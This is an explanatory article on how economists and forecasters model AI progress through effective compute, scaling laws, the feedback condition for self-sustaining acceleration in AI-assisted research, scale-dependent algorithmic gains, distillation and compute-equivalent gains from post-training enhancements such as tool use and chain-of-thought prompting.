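# AI capability gains that need no new pretraining run or fit no single compute multiplier

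## Effective compute and the two stages of AI research models

A two-stage model of AI progress is a set of equations describing how research effort leads to more capable AI. In the research stage, people and AI systems find better ways to train AI. In the capability stage, a developer combines those methods with computing power to build more capable AI. Economists and forecasters use these equations to estimate how fast AI will improve and whether AI that helps with AI research could make progress accelerate on its own.

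Most versions rely on effective compute, an accounting device that treats a better method as if it were extra computing power. It describes some improvements well and others poorly. For example, a developer can make an existing model much more useful by connecting it to a web browser or letting it work longer on each problem, without training a new model. To understand why effective compute fits some improvements poorly, readers need to know roughly how developers build a language model and exactly what the equations assume.

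### Training and running a language model

Pretraining is the first and usually the largest phase of training. It repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers inside it, to improve its predictions of each next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text and other data. The usual score is the loss, an average penalty for giving low probability to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is the same quantity on another scale. OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), describes this process in *Perplexity and Intelligence* as training a compressor or, equivalently, a predictor, and regards most other techniques in modern AI as ways of harnessing the intelligence it produces.

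Post-training is all training after pretraining. Developers fine-tune the model on examples of good answers and use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever scored well. According to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, a post by Anthropic's chief science officer (Kaplan, 2026), models learn to solve science problems, write code and behave as helpful assistants during reinforcement learning. Pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. Inference means running the finished model, and the compute it uses is separate from training compute (T), the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to make the model.

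What ties training compute to results is a family of regularities called scaling laws. OpenAI researchers set out the best-known early example in *Scaling laws for neural language models* (2020): loss falls as a power law in model size, dataset size and training compute, with some of the trends holding over more than seven orders of magnitude. Details such as the width or depth of the network mattered little within a wide range. A later version, by Hoffmann and colleagues in 2022, has the form

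loss = m + a/N^α + b/D^β

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and a, b, α and β are constants that researchers fit to data. The term m is the loss that would remain even with an infinitely large model and dataset. Training compute is approximately 6 × N × D, so a model with 10 billion parameters and 200 billion training tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP.

In *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025) found that, with the ratio of tokens to parameters fixed, a simple power law accurately describes how the logarithm of accuracy on several popular benchmarks changes with the training budget. Researchers had long thought that task performance, unlike loss, was too erratic to predict in this way. A two-stage model needs a regularity of this kind because its second stage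 turns compute into capability.

### Algorithmic efficiency and effective compute

A scaling law describes a single training method. In a February 2026 essay for the research group Epoch AI, Anson Ho explains the effect of a better method with a graph of capability against training compute. The better method moves the whole line to the left, so the developer reaches any given capability with less compute. The size of the shift is the compute multiplier. Algorithmic efficiency (A) is the accumulated result of such shifts, measured against a reference method. If the reference method needs 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain capability and today's method needs 10²³, then A is 10.

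Effective compute is the product A × T. If A triples and T quadruples in a year, effective compute rises twelvefold, and the new model should be as capable as one trained by the old method with twelve times the compute. Because the two factors multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add, so in this example algorithms supply about 44 percent of the year's gain and compute supplies the rest.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) measures how fast A grows by letting the effective size of both the model and the dataset in the Hoffmann formula grow exponentially with time, then fitting the result to about 230 language models from 2012 to 2023. It estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every 8 months, with a confidence interval of around 5 to 14 months, equivalent to a gain of a little under threefold a year. *The Economics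 of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure, the training time needed to match the pretraining loss of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. In the Epoch AI essay, Ho's best guess for all training, including post-training, is tenfold a year, with an 80 percent range from twofold to fiftyfold. Relying on any one of these figures would be unwise.

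"Algorithmic" is also slightly misleading, since better data counts towards A. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, tested how much this matters. They took a published model recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of these recipes and collections. They could not compare losses because the training data differed, so they scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks. At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data was equivalent to 12.0 times as much compute, and better model design over the same period to 3.7 times as much.

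Patel and Han still see a role for model design. They suspect that small models gain more from clean data than large ones do, and they think model research contributed mainly by making large training runs possible, keeping them stable and within memory limits. This second point is hard to fit into the accounting, because a technique that lets a lab train on ten times as many chips without the run collapsing may do little for A at a fixed budget. It instead raises the T that the lab can use.

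### The research stage

Tom Davidson's 2023 report on AI takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, strongly influenced the compute-centred approach to forecasting. Davidson treated all algorithmic progress as an increase in effective compute, so that one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. He then used effective compute in an economic growth model in which AI gradually automates research. Researchers had already used effective compute to measure progress in computer vision.

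Cunningham and colleagues give a more compact version, and the discussion from here on uses their baseline model, which is expressed in elasticities. An elasticity is the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1 percent and the other inputs stay fixed. If 1 percent more fertilizer gives 0.5 percent more wheat, the elasticity of wheat with respect to fertilizer is 0.5. In symbols, ε(Y, X) = ∂log Y / ∂log X, and for a power function Y = Xᵃ the elasticity is the exponent a.

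The research stage starts from a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Write L for research labor and Ȧ ("A-dot") for the amount by which A increases per unit of time. The Jones law of motion is usually written

Ȧ = L^λ × A^(1−β)

The exponent λ measures how much extra progress comes from adding researchers at a given moment. The exponent 1 − β is the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A, which describes how past discoveries affect the next ones. Past progress helps less than proportionally when β is between 0 and 1, while each advance makes the next one harder in absolute terms when β is above 1.

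Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, L^λ / A^β. If β is 0.5 and the research staff stays the same size, diminishing returns halve the growth rate by the time A has quadrupled. To keep A growing at a steady percentage, labor has to grow at β/λ times the growth rate of A. Economists have found similar diminishing returns in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where the elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A is well below 1. Studies of software and AI algorithms likewise suggest that past discoveries alone do not speed up later research enough to make progress accelerate.

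AI research has an additional input, which is AI. The baseline model therefore lets AI capability (C) contribute to discovery alongside people:

Ȧ = F(L, C, A)

Cunningham and colleagues deliberately leave F unspecified and use only the elasticities in their argument. They think nobody knows F's shape, because nobody understands very well how human and machine researchers differ or how much additional intelligence is worth in research.

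### The capability stage

The other half of the model determines C from algorithmic efficiency and training compute. C is hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses the length of the tasks that a system can complete, measured by the time they take people. Another option is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on the method of *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Individual benchmarks go out of date within months or a few years as models reach the top scores, so the method estimates the difficulty of many benchmarks and the capability of many models together, on one scale. It makes no assumption about how capability depends on training compute, which makes it useful for studying that relationship.

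For the general argument it is enough that C rises with A and with T. When Cunningham and colleagues come to put numbers in, they assume something stronger:

C = C(A × T)

The C on the right is a function whose only argument is effective compute. A 1 percent rise in A and a 1 percent rise in T both raise the product by 1 percent, so they must have the same effect on capability: ε(C, A) = ε(C, T). This is convenient because outsiders can seldom observe A, but they can plot capability against training compute, and if the equality holds, the slope of that plot also gives the effect of better algorithms. The paper acknowledges that the equality fails for scale-dependent improvements, whose compute multiplier changes with T.

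### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

The two stages form a loop. Better algorithms produce more capable AI, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Whether the loop makes progress speed up is a matter of arithmetic. Hold L and T fixed and let A rise by 1 percent. Two things happen to the rate of discovery:

- Past progress affects it directly, changing Ȧ by ε(Ȧ, A) percent.
- Capability rises by ε(C, A) percent, and each percent of that raises Ȧ by ε(Ȧ, C) percent. The effect around the loop is the product of the two.

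The sum of these effects is the total elasticity of Ȧ with respect to A. Now the growth rate of A is Ȧ divided by A, so when A goes up by 1 percent the growth rate changes by the total elasticity minus 1, in percent. It rises only if

ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

and this is the condition for self-sustaining acceleration. Below 1, growth continues but slows down as A increases. At exactly 1, growth is exponential.

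If, for example, the direct elasticity is 0.4, ε(C, A) is 0.5 and ε(Ȧ, C) is 0.8, the total is 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.8, and each doubling of A cuts its growth rate by about 13 percent. If AI becomes more useful in research and ε(Ȧ, C) rises to 1.4, the total becomes 1.1 and each doubling of A raises its growth rate by about 7 percent. If the total stayed at 1.1 forever and A initially tripled each year, A would become infinite in the equations after about nine years. But the elasticities can fall as research runs short of chips, data or human judgment, and the acceleration would then be temporary. Faster growth in A also does not guarantee faster growth in C, since A could accelerate while capability approached a ceiling.

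In this model, progress could slow down even if AI did all of the research, because ideas could become harder to find faster than better AI could make up for it. The model therefore does not support the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" bring about an intelligence explosion. Acceleration also does not require full automation. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors point out that writers have used "recursive self-improvement" for everything from any feedback at all to fully autonomous growth. To avoid this ambiguity, the paper examines only whether feedback is strong enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Its rough calibration puts total feedback below that threshold for now. The note identifies the effect of capability on the rate of algorithmic progress as the most uncertain link.

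### Two assumptions about how improvements act

Calculations of this kind assume that every improvement acts through A × T, and that it raises capability either at once or only after a training run.

GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that Lorica (2026) highlights in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, show the problem with the channel. They had roughly the same pretraining loss, yet their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. To keep C = C(A × T), one has to treat those 22 points as an increase in A, calculated from how much more training compute GPT-4o would have needed to reach 149. This can give a number for one pair of models, but using that number in the formula means assuming it would also hold for models with ten or a hundred times the compute, which a single pair cannot show.

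The estimates of A are also narrower than its definition. By definition, A could include any method that saves training compute, but Ho and colleagues explicitly leave out improvements to already-trained models, such as better fine-tuning, prompts that make a model reason step by step, and search over possible answers. Cunningham and colleagues take the growth rate for A in their calibration from that study. If much of the recent progress came from the omitted improvements, the measured A is too small.

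Pretraining still matters. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) analysed figures that OpenAI published for 13 of its models, all tested on the same held-out sample of the company's code. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, about seven times as fast. Effective compute in pretraining is evidently still growing, though a loss curve alone doesn't show how much of the growth comes from A and how much from T.

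Taken literally, the baseline equations make every improvement instantaneous, because capability at any moment depends on A at that moment. This is wrong for a better pretraining method, such as a new optimizer, which improves capability only when a lab trains its next model. Letting A affect C only through a new training run would be about right for the optimizer but wrong for a new tool or a better prompt, which can improve an existing model the same day. Davidson's report for Open Philanthropy lists the neglect of lags between developing and deploying AI among its limitations.

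A fixed delay leaves the elasticities unchanged, so the threshold stays at 1. The delay does affect the generation time, which is the time for one full turn of the loop in which better AI improves the research that produces better AI. For the same elasticities, a longer generation time means slower growth, and its length depends on which kind of improvement drives the loop.

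## When an improvement fits a single compute multiplier

Whether a developer has to pretrain a new model to benefit from an improvement is independent of whether a single compute multiplier describes the improvement's effect. Each combination of answers has a familiar example. Discussions of AI progress often merge the two questions, so that "algorithmic progress" comes to mean gains that arrive with a new model and multiply its training compute.

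| | One multiplier describes it well | No single multiplier describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Needs a new pretraining run | A better optimizer | The move from LSTMs to Transformers |
| Improves an existing model | Quantization | Web access |

An optimizer is the rule that turns prediction errors into changes to a model's parameters. A better optimizer saves roughly a fixed percentage of the compute in each new pretraining run. The move from LSTMs to Transformers also required new models, but it was worth far more to labs with a lot of compute than to labs with a little. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) reads a text one token at a time and carries a running summary forward. A Transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, compares each token directly with earlier ones.

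Quantization stores a finished model's parameters in fewer bits, so the model gives nearly the same answers on less hardware. Web access lets a finished model look up facts that weren't in its training data.

Quantization has a multiplier, but it applies to inference compute. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues account for such gains by adding a second stock, inference efficiency, which multiplies the compute available for running models just as A multiplies T. If quantization halves the compute needed for an answer, inference efficiency doubles and A does not change. The gain can still speed up research, because the same chips can now run twice as many AI researchers.

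Some improvements need a new pretraining run but help only at inference, such as multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a Transformer needs to generate text. When Google's Noam Shazeer introduced it in 2019, it hardly changed the resources needed for training but cut the time to generate a token from 46 microseconds to 3.8, according to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (Sanderson, Foley and colleagues, 2025).

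### Four tests for a true multiplier

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) defines the multiplier precisely, as a function of training compute. The definition, slightly rearranged, is that if the old method needs k(T) × T FLOP to match a model trained by the new method with T FLOP, then k(T) is the new method's multiplier at T.

To record an improvement as a rise in the single number A, k has to be a constant, and a few other things have to hold as well. A true multiplier passes four tests:

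- It is the same at every compute scale.
- It is the same across tasks.
- Some finite amount of extra compute would match it.
- It combines with other improvements by simple multiplication.

An improvement can fail all of these and still be enormously valuable. The product A × T will just misstate its effect.

Failures of scale and of finite matching are easy to see on the graph of capability against training compute in Ho's essay for Epoch AI. A true multiplier shifts the line equally far at every level of capability. Suppose the multiplier k is 3, and the old method needs 10²² FLOP for one level of capability and 10²⁴ for a higher one. The new method needs a third as much for each, so on a logarithmic compute axis the line shifts by the same distance at both levels.

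If the new method also makes the line steeper, the gap widens to the right, so k(T) grows with T. Further to the left, the lines may cross. Below the crossing point the new method is worse, so a lab that tested it only at that scale would reject it.

When an improvement raises the ceiling on capability, the old line of capability against compute flattens out while the new one keeps climbing. The horizontal gap between them, which gives the compute multiplier, grows without limit as capability approaches the old ceiling. Above that ceiling the multiplier is undefined, or informally infinite, because no amount of compute would get the old method there. Web access raises the ceiling on questions about recent events, since a model can't learn today's news from pretraining on old text. Reinforcement learning methods can also differ in the ceilings they approach.

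The requirement that a multiplier be the same across tasks gets less attention. A training method might be worth ten times the compute on programming problems and 1.5 times on everything else, so anyone who wants one number for A has to choose the tasks first. For the feedback loop, the relevant tasks are those that make up AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore separate "narrow" capability, which helps improve algorithms, from "broad" capability, which raises economic output. Only narrow capability enters their condition for self-sustaining acceleration in A. A multiplier measured on an average of many benchmarks could be accurate and still give the wrong strength for the loop.

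Nearly all the evidence on whether multipliers hold across scales concerns pretraining loss, which is only one measure of performance. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an August 2026 article from a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, points out that nobody has produced a clean curve showing how the multiplier changes with compute for performance on real tasks.

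### Small gains that do not multiply

Most estimates of algorithmic progress assume that multipliers are constant. Ho and colleagues' 8-month halving time, for instance, implies a gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to identify which inventions produced that gain.

They began with ablations, experiments that remove or replace one component at a time. In each one, they swapped one part of a small modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters for its older equivalent, retuned the learning rate and trained on 20 tokens per parameter. Then they compared the compute each variant needed to reach a loss of 5.3, the lowest loss all of them could reach.

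The gains were small. A newer activation function, the simple nonlinear step inside each layer, gave the same improvement as 1.17 times the compute. The multiplier was 1.44 for rotary position encoding, which represents token order by rotating vectors, 1.87 for moving the normalization step from after each block to before it, and 1.67 for using the AdamW optimizer instead of the older stochastic gradient descent. Newer schedules for changing the learning rate during training gave less than 5 percent. The papers that introduced these methods generally reported larger gains than later comparisons did.

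Even these gains did not multiply. The team built a "retro" Transformer that combined an older activation function, normalization method, position encoding and learning-rate schedule. Based on the product of the separate estimates, the modern version should have been 3.55 times as efficient as the retro one, but it was 1.33 times as efficient. For the whole path from LSTM to modern Transformer, the predicted gain was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times.

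Gundlach and colleagues suggest that old components work poorly in new systems. A Model T engine would probably perform worse in a modern car than it did in a Model T, because the parts around it don't fit it. An old component in a modern Transformer may be at a similar disadvantage, so replacing parts one at a time makes each newer part look more valuable than it was. Multiplying the gains reported in separate papers will therefore overestimate A.

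The experiments accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Published estimates for inventions the team did not test multiplied that by less than 10, so the total gain was below 100-fold, far short of 22,000-fold.

### The Transformer's growing advantage

To study scaling, the team then trained LSTMs with 1.6 to 20.5 million parameters and Transformers with 1.6 to 29 million on a public collection of web text, and fitted a curve to the best loss at each compute budget. After they subtracted an assumed minimum loss of 1.9, the remaining loss fell in proportion to compute^−0.093 for the modern Transformer and compute^−0.067 for the LSTM.

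Because these exponents differ, the multiplier grows with compute. To match a Transformer trained with T FLOP, an LSTM needs compute proportional to T^(0.093/0.067), or about T^1.39. Dividing by T gives the multiplier, k(T) ∝ T^0.39. Every tenfold increase in the Transformer's compute makes the multiplier about 2.4 times as large.

The measurements show the same growth. In the 2026 revision of the paper, the Transformer's advantage is 7.9-fold at a loss of 5.3, which it reaches with about 10¹⁵ FLOP, and 29-fold at a loss of 4.4, which takes about 3 × 10¹⁶ FLOP. (The first version gave 6.3 and 26, which other writers often quote.) Extrapolating the curves to the compute budgets of 2017, when the Transformer appeared, gives about 77-fold. Sanderson and colleagues estimated 20- to 50-fold by comparing the training compute of the first Transformers with that of the best earlier translation systems.

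The retro Transformer's exponent was 0.089, close to the modern Transformer's, so its four older components had little effect on the exponent. The choice between AdamW and stochastic gradient descent also had little effect on it. As far as these small experiments can show, improvements of this kind have a constant compute multiplier.

Another scale-dependent improvement was a change in how to divide a compute budget between model size and training data. OpenAI's 2020 scaling laws implied that most of any increase should go into model size. Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2022 that model size and data should grow about equally, a rule known as Chinchilla scaling after the model they trained with it. Gundlach and colleagues derive a formula for the benefit of switching, which gives a multiplier of about 2.6 at 10¹⁶ FLOP, almost exactly 1 at 10¹⁹ and about 9 at 2 × 10²³. A lab that tested the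 change at 10¹⁹ FLOP would therefore have seen almost no benefit.

The revised paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM when the curves are extended to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, a typical large budget for 2023. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for 88 percent of this gain, measured on a logarithmic scale because gains multiply (on that scale, a tenfold gain is half of a hundredfold gain). The first version extended its curves to 2 × 10²³ FLOP, the budget for 2025, and estimated a 21,400-fold gain, with 91 percent coming from the same two changes.

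These totals depend on compute growing. Forethought compares the first version's total of 21,400 with 155, the figure for a world in which training runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. Most of that 155 still comes from the Transformer.

Scale dependence also means that measured progress depends on the reference method. Suppose a lab trains the same mixture-of-experts Transformer every year with more compute. This design uses only a fraction of its parameters for each token, and Gundlach and colleagues assume that this is worth a constant factor of 2 over an ordinary Transformer. Although the design never changes, the lab's algorithmic efficiency grows by about 63 percent a year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against an ordinary Transformer.

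This is a serious problem for the research stage of the model. If A is measured against an old reference, some of its growth comes from larger training runs, and an economist who attributes all of it to researchers will overestimate what research produces. Ho concludes in the essay for Epoch AI that existing estimates of the returns to research are too high for this reason, which makes rapid progress without more compute less likely than those estimates imply.

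### How far the curves can be trusted

Ho also raises the objection that the study extrapolates over about five orders of magnitude. Its experiments ended below 10¹⁷ FLOP for LSTMs and around 10¹⁸ for Transformers, while its totals are for models at 10²² or 10²³. The difference between the slopes might change over that range.

The LSTM side of the comparison is weaker because Gundlach and colleagues found very little earlier work on scaling LSTMs, whereas many researchers have spent years learning how to scale Transformers. Turning off dropout, a technique that randomly disables parts of a network during training, was alone enough to cut a small LSTM's loss from 6.5 to 5.9. Better settings might also change the slope of the scaling curve. Similarly, researchers long thought stochastic gradient descent was inherently bad for training Transformers, until others found settings that removed most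 of its disadvantage.

In the paper's sensitivity analysis, changing the gap between the two exponents by 25 percent in either direction, while keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP, moves the total from 3,360 to as little as 485 or as much as 35,860. The Transformer and Chinchilla scaling account for most of the gain throughout that range.

Earlier studies had mixed results on whether architecture changes the scaling exponent. One on speech models also found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs, but one on translation found little difference between architectures. The measured widening of the Transformer's advantage from 7.9 to 29 is still good evidence that one multiplier cannot describe the Transformer, but the size of the advantage at the frontier is much less certain.

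The list of inventions is also incomplete. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on training data, and Patel and Han measured a 12-fold gain from data at 10¹⁹ FLOP, which suggests that the omission is large. Ho thinks better data and scale dependence both matter, and that neither fully explains the measured progress. In early 2026 Ho noted that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data explains more easily than scale dependence does.

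Gains from data may also depend on scale, but shrink as compute grows. Forethought cites a study in which filtering the training data helped at small compute budgets but became less useful at larger ones, until it was best not to filter at all. Forethought also doubts that the gain from mixtures of experts is a constant factor of 2. Two studies disagree on its size, with one estimating 7-fold at 10²² FLOP and the other 20-fold at 10²⁰, but both found that it grew with compute. If it does, scale-dependent changes account for even more of the progress than Gundlach and colleagues calculated.

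### Sorting improvements by compute dependence

Sanderson and colleagues tried to sort improvements into two classes. They call an improvement compute-independent if it helps about equally at all scales, and compute-dependent if it helps little or even hurts at small scales but helps a lot at large ones. They tested several improvements on nanoGPT, a small open-source version of GPT-2, at two sizes. Each model trained for 50,000 steps, about a twelfth of what the full-size nanoGPT model needs to converge. The multiplier is the number of steps the baseline took to reach a given loss, divided by the number the modified model took.

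| Change | Multiplier, 50 million parameters | Multiplier, 110 million parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Both, plus FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |

FlashAttention does the same arithmetic as ordinary attention but moves less data inside the chip. Its compute multiplier was about 1 because it doesn't reduce the number of FLOP. It cut the larger model's training time from 484 minutes to 320, but effective compute doesn't count that gain.

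Sanderson and colleagues classify layer normalization and rotary encoding as compute-independent because they helped at both model sizes, and the two attention methods as compute-dependent because they stopped doing harm in the larger model. This classification is generous, since the gains from layer normalization and rotary encoding shrank considerably when the model roughly doubled in size, and the combined gain fell by almost half. By a strict test, neither layer normalization nor rotary encoding has a constant multiplier.

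Two model sizes are also too few to establish a trend, and the attention results for the larger model are inconsistent. Both attention methods reached a lower loss than the baseline, so by the study's own definition their multipliers should be at least 1, but the table gives 0.93 and 0.96. In the smaller model, the three helpful changes did combine almost as multiplication predicts, with a combined multiplier of 3.48 against a product of 3.65, so the failure to multiply that Gundlach and colleagues found is evidently not universal.

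Josephson (2025), a member of the team, estimates in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that compute-dependent advances account for perhaps 99 percent of the cumulative historical gain, and argues that researchers needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate them. This conclusion is drawn from the literature and is stronger than the team's experiments could support. If it is right, AI systems doing research on a fixed stock of chips would have trouble finding the most valuable improvements.

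Tom Davidson, who wrote the Open Philanthropy report on takeoff speeds, disagrees. He argues that researchers can extrapolate from small experiments, and that algorithmic progress has not slowed even though the world can carry out fewer and fewer training runs at the frontier. Josephson replies that an experiment on a few hundred of Nvidia's H100 chips is small compared with the training of GPT-4 but vast by the standards of a few years earlier, and may be just large enough to reveal an improvement that works only at scale. Both could be right. A series of small runs can reveal a slope, as the LSTM experiments show, but only if the runs are large enough for the new method to have begun to outperform the old one.

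### When algorithms outrun compute

Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme formula to show what scale dependence could do to the feedback loop:

C = min(A, T) × T

Here min(A, T) is the smaller of A and T, measured in comparable units. Suppose T is 100. With A at 10, capability is 10 × 100 = 1,000. If A rises to 100, capability rises to 10,000. If A rises to 1,000, capability stays at 10,000, because min(1,000, 100) is still 100. With fixed compute, better algorithms stop helping once A reaches T, so capability can never exceed T².

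The elasticities show why this is easy to miss. While A is below T, capability equals A × T, and ε(C, A) and ε(C, T) are both 1. Once A exceeds T, capability equals T², so ε(C, T) is 2 and ε(C, A) is 0. An outsider who plotted capability against compute would see the slope double. If they also assumed that the two elasticities are equal, as the paper's calibration does, they would conclude that better algorithms had become twice as valuable, when better algorithms had in fact stopped raising capability.

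The term ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) in the condition for self-sustaining acceleration would drop to zero, however good AI was at research. A could then accelerate only if past discoveries were enough on their own, which historical estimates for software and AI don't support. Even if A did accelerate, capability would stay flat.

The surplus of algorithms would still have some value. With A at 1,000, a lab that doubled T from 100 to 200 would raise capability fourfold, from 10,000 to 40,000, whereas under ordinary effective compute capability would only double. The surplus would raise capability only once the lab had more chips, so the lag between research and capability would depend on how fast the lab could get them.

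Real improvements are less extreme than this. The Transformer's multiplier grows gradually with compute, and it was already useful at 10¹⁵ FLOP. The formula also takes as given the kind of algorithms people discover. Cunningham and colleagues reply that researchers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because compute was growing. Economists call this directed technical change. A lab that expects ten times as many chips in two years has good reason to look for methods that suit large runs and little reason to perfect methods for small ones, and nobody could have validated methods for enormous runs without the chips. If compute stopped growing, or if an AI system had to improve itself on a fixed budget, research might turn towards making better use of small runs, as academic labs already do to some extent.

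The reply is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Throughout the period that Gundlach and colleagues studied, academic researchers had small budgets and strong reason to look for gains at small scale. Yet the post-2017 Transformer changes that the team tested together gave only a 1.33-fold gain at that scale. However, the data gains that Patel and Han measured show that a fixed small budget can still achieve much more than it used to.

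Forethought adds that the past may be a poor guide in either direction. If larger budgets make new kinds of algorithms worth finding, the supply of good ideas changes as compute grows. Even a badly implemented Transformer would easily beat an LSTM in 2026, so a discovery that takes great skill at one scale may be obvious at a larger one. Research on fixed compute might then be slow at 10²⁷ FLOP but fast at 10³², where many more useful algorithms could be found.

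### Distillation

Distillation trains a smaller "student" model to reproduce the outputs of a larger "teacher". It can look like a huge gain in algorithmic efficiency. Ho's essay for Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, a compressed version of Google's language model BERT. DistilBERT kept 97 percent of BERT's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters, and took about 3 percent of the compute to train. On the usual accounting, that is a compute multiplier of more than 30.

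The usual accounting leaves out the compute used to train the teacher. If training the teacher took 100 units of compute and training the student took 3, the developer has used 103 units to get a model slightly worse than one that took 100. Anyone who already has the teacher, or can train on its outputs, does save compute, but only because somebody has already done the larger run. The same problem arises when a larger model writes synthetic data for a smaller one.

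Distillation shifts the curve of capability against compute to the left only at capability levels that some model has already reached. If the largest training run so far used 10²⁵ FLOP, distillation can reproduce much of the result with less compute. A true multiplier would also let a developer get a better result from another 10²⁵ FLOP, which distillation does not.

A common way to estimate A is to pick a level of capability and track the least compute anyone has needed to reach it. A distilled model lowers that figure whether or not the best models have improved. Some researchers try to exclude such models and still find rapid progress, so distillation cannot fully explain the measured gains. But it is often hard to tell which models to exclude. Ho sees some chance that even o3, a leading model when it came out, was partly distilled from the larger GPT-4.5.

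In a two-stage model, distillation should count as a reduction in the compute needed for existing capabilities. It can still speed up research, since models that need less compute let each chip run more AI researchers, and it helps other developers catch up. Distillation can raise a follower's measured algorithmic efficiency thirtyfold without changing the leader's.

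## Measuring post-training gains in units of training compute

Teaching a finished model to use a calculator adds almost nothing to its training compute. The improvement's compute-equivalent gain is how much extra training compute would have improved the model by the same amount. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) introduced this measure in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* because different techniques help with different tasks. Ten points on a mathematics test and ten points on a general-knowledge quiz may represent very different amounts of progress, and converting both into training compute makes them roughly comparable.

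The term "post-training enhancements" covers anything that improves a model after its initial training, including prompts and tools that involve no further training.

### Calculating the gain

The calculation has four steps:

1. Take a model trained with C FLOP and measure its score on a benchmark.
2. Add the enhancement and measure the new score.
3. Estimate C′, the training compute that a model without the enhancement would need to reach the new score.
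4. Divide C′ by C.

The result is again the multiplier k(T), measured for one enhancement on one benchmark. Strictly, every model compared should split its compute optimally between model size and data.

Davidson and colleagues used other researchers' published results and ran no experiments of their own. Some of these results came from mathematics problems, where a model wrote many solutions to each problem and a verifier, a second model trained to judge solutions, picked one. Earlier verifiers had learned only from final answers, so a solution that reached the right answer through faulty reasoning counted as correct. Researchers at OpenAI instead had people mark every step, and the verifier trained on those marks raised the score by about 8 percentage points.

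Converting the 8 points into compute requires a scaling curve. With the older kind of verifier, the model scored 52 percent, and a larger model with roughly 200 times as much pretraining compute scored 72 percent, 20 points higher. If the score rises linearly with the logarithm of compute, adding 8 points is equivalent to multiplying compute by 200^(8/20), a gain of about 8. In general, if multiplying compute by R adds s points, an enhancement that adds d points has a gain of R^(d/s).

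Published results are often too sparse to fit a curve but still give a lower bound. In an earlier experiment on school mathematics problems, a version of GPT-3 with about 6 billion parameters generated 100 solutions to each problem and submitted the one its verifier rated highest. It did better than the 175-billion-parameter version, which had been fine-tuned on the same training problems but had no verifier. Both were pretrained on 300 billion tokens, so the larger model had used about 26 times as much compute, and the gain from the verifier was equivalent to more than a 26-fold increase in training compute.

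### Gains and costs in 2023

Davidson and colleagues sort enhancements into five categories. The table gives an example of each and the one-time compute it requires, as a share of the original training compute.

| Category | Example | Compute-equivalent gain | One-time cost | Inference compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | Fine-tuning a model to use a calculator, a search engine and other tools | Over 20 on facts, mathematics and dates | 0.1% | Unchanged |
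| Prompting | Chain of thought, which gets the model to reason step by step | Over 9 on many benchmarks | None | Up to 10 times |
| Scaffolding | LATS, an agent that explores many possible courses of action | Over 10 on programming | None | About 80 times |
| Solution selection | A verifier that chooses among 100 solutions | Over 26 on school mathematics | 0.05% | About 200 times |
| Data generation | Fine-tuning on programming puzzles that the model wrote and solved itself | Over 22 on programming | 0.04% | Unchanged |

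Most of the gains that could be estimated were equivalent to increasing training compute more than 5-fold, and many to increasing it more than 20-fold. The one-time compute needed to achieve a gain was typically under 1 percent of training compute and never more than about 10 percent.

Those compute figures don't include people's time. The step-by-step verifier took about 0.001 percent of pretraining compute, but it also required 800,000 human judgments. At five seconds each, that is more than 1,100 hours of work.

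The gain also leaves out inference compute. The small GPT-3 model used about 200 times as much compute per question with its verifier as without it. A single answer from the large model takes only about 26 times as much compute as one from the small model alone, so the small model with its verifier used nearly 8 times as much compute per question as the large one. Using more inference compute to save training compute makes sense for somebody who wants to demonstrate a capability once, but often not for a company answering millions of questions.

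These findings cover models from 2020 to 2023, such as GPT-3, Google's PaLM and the first GPT-4. Developers have since built several of the techniques into ordinary models. A reasoning model already works through a problem in steps, so prompting it to do so would probably improve its performance much less than chain-of-thought prompting improved models in 2022.

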